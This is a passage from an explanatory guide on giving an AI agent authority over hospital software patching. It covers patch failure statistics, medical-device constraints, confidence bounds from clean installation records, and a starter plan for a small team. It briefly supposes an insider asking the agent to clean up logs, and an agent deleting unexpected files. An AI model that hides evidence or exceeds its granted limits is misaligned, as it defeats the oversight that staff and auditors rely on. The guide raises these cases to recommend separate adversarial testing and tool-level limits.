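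Beattie and colleagues also measured how often patches went wrong. Of 112 patches for flaws from 1999 to 2001, the makers revised or withdrew 20 (18%), and half of those problems took 18 days or more to come to light. The researchers suggested patching after 10 or 30 days, which would be far too late for a flaw that attackers can exploit within hours. The data are too old for 18% to be a good estimate for today's patches, but a 72-hour release still can't catch faults that take longer to appear. Memory is an unreliable substitute for data because administrators remember the bad patches and forget the ones that worked, as Shostack, one of the researchers, pointed out in *Microsoft and Security*.

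For the hospital device, a financial estimate also omits the most important loss, which is the injury a patient could suffer if the pump fails or is tampered with. The hospital may not be free to install the patch either. NIST notes that some manufacturers must test and certify an update first, and that a customer who installs it early may lose the warranty and future support. The agent can report that the device is vulnerable, while clinical engineers isolate it further and arrange the update with the manufacturer.

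### What a clean record proves

Before promoting the agent to level 4, the head of IT operations wants to know how often its installations do harm. Suppose it has completed 300 without causing harm. If 1% of installations were harmful, the chance of 300 harmless ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. She can therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of harmless installations gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

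| Independent installations without harm | Failure rate is probably below | Machines harmed in a full release at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Three hundred clean installations are therefore only modest evidence that a release to 10,000 machines is safe. The release could still harm 100 machines, which is why level 4 still needs stages and rollback. One harmful installation among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

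The calculation also requires the installations to be independent. Putting one patch on 300 identical laptops is closer to one trial than to 300, because a fault on one will probably appear on all of them. If the hospital counts each patch as a single trial and handles 40 a month, it needs seven and a half months to reach 300. Staff must also have checked each result, since an unchecked installation is not evidence of success.

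Even a long clean record is almost no evidence of how an agent will handle malicious requests. An agent could install 3,000 patches correctly without ever having been asked to clean up the logs. The hospital should test this separately by sending the agent requests like the insider's, in many different wordings, and confirming that the patching tool rejects anything outside the limits.

A new model weakens the evidence because the 300 installations tested the old one. The new model may be better on average and still misread an error message that the old one handled correctly. Even a change to the written instructions can matter, because models are sensitive to small differences in wording, as Reid and colleagues note. A new tool lets the agent do things that the old record could not have covered. If someone gives the agent a command to free up disk space, for example, 300 clean installations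 don't show which files it will delete.

The hospital can still rely on tests showing that the patching tool refuses unsigned patches and requests to patch medical devices, as long as the tool and its settings stay the same, because those refusals never depended on the model. It has to gather new evidence about the agent's judgement. The agent can start by repeating old cases on test machines, then return to level 3. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model so that the hospital can do this.

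### Where a small team should start

A team of three that needs to patch faster this month should leave the agent until later. NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems* (2022) demonstrates how existing tools can handle inventory, routine and emergency patching, and the isolation of machines that cannot take a patch. The team could work in this order:

1. List every machine that outsiders can reach, with its software and the person who can approve an outage. Then extend the list to the rest, using automatic discovery to keep it current.
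2. Disconnect machines that don't need to be on the internet, and remove software that nobody uses. Each removal means fewer patches later.
3. Turn on automatic updates for ordinary staff computers, and catch up on overdue patches. An emergency patch may not install until earlier ones are in place.
4. Restore one server from backup and remove one patch from a laptop, timing both. Until this works, the team cannot call its changes reversible.
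5. Choose a first group of about 1% of machines, and set up the health checks in the existing patching tool.
6. Write the emergency plan and the standing approval on one page, and agree who answers the phone at night, at weekends and on holidays.
7. Rehearse with a routine patch as though it were due in 72 hours, and record where the time goes.
8. Give an agent level 1 authority, and compare its rankings with the team's own.

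The first two steps protect the hospital even if the team gets no further. The rehearsal shows whether an agent would help. If the team spends 20 of the 72 hours matching flaw notices to machines, an agent that only makes recommendations could save much of that time. If the team spends those hours waiting for a manager to approve a restart, the hospital needs a better rota instead.
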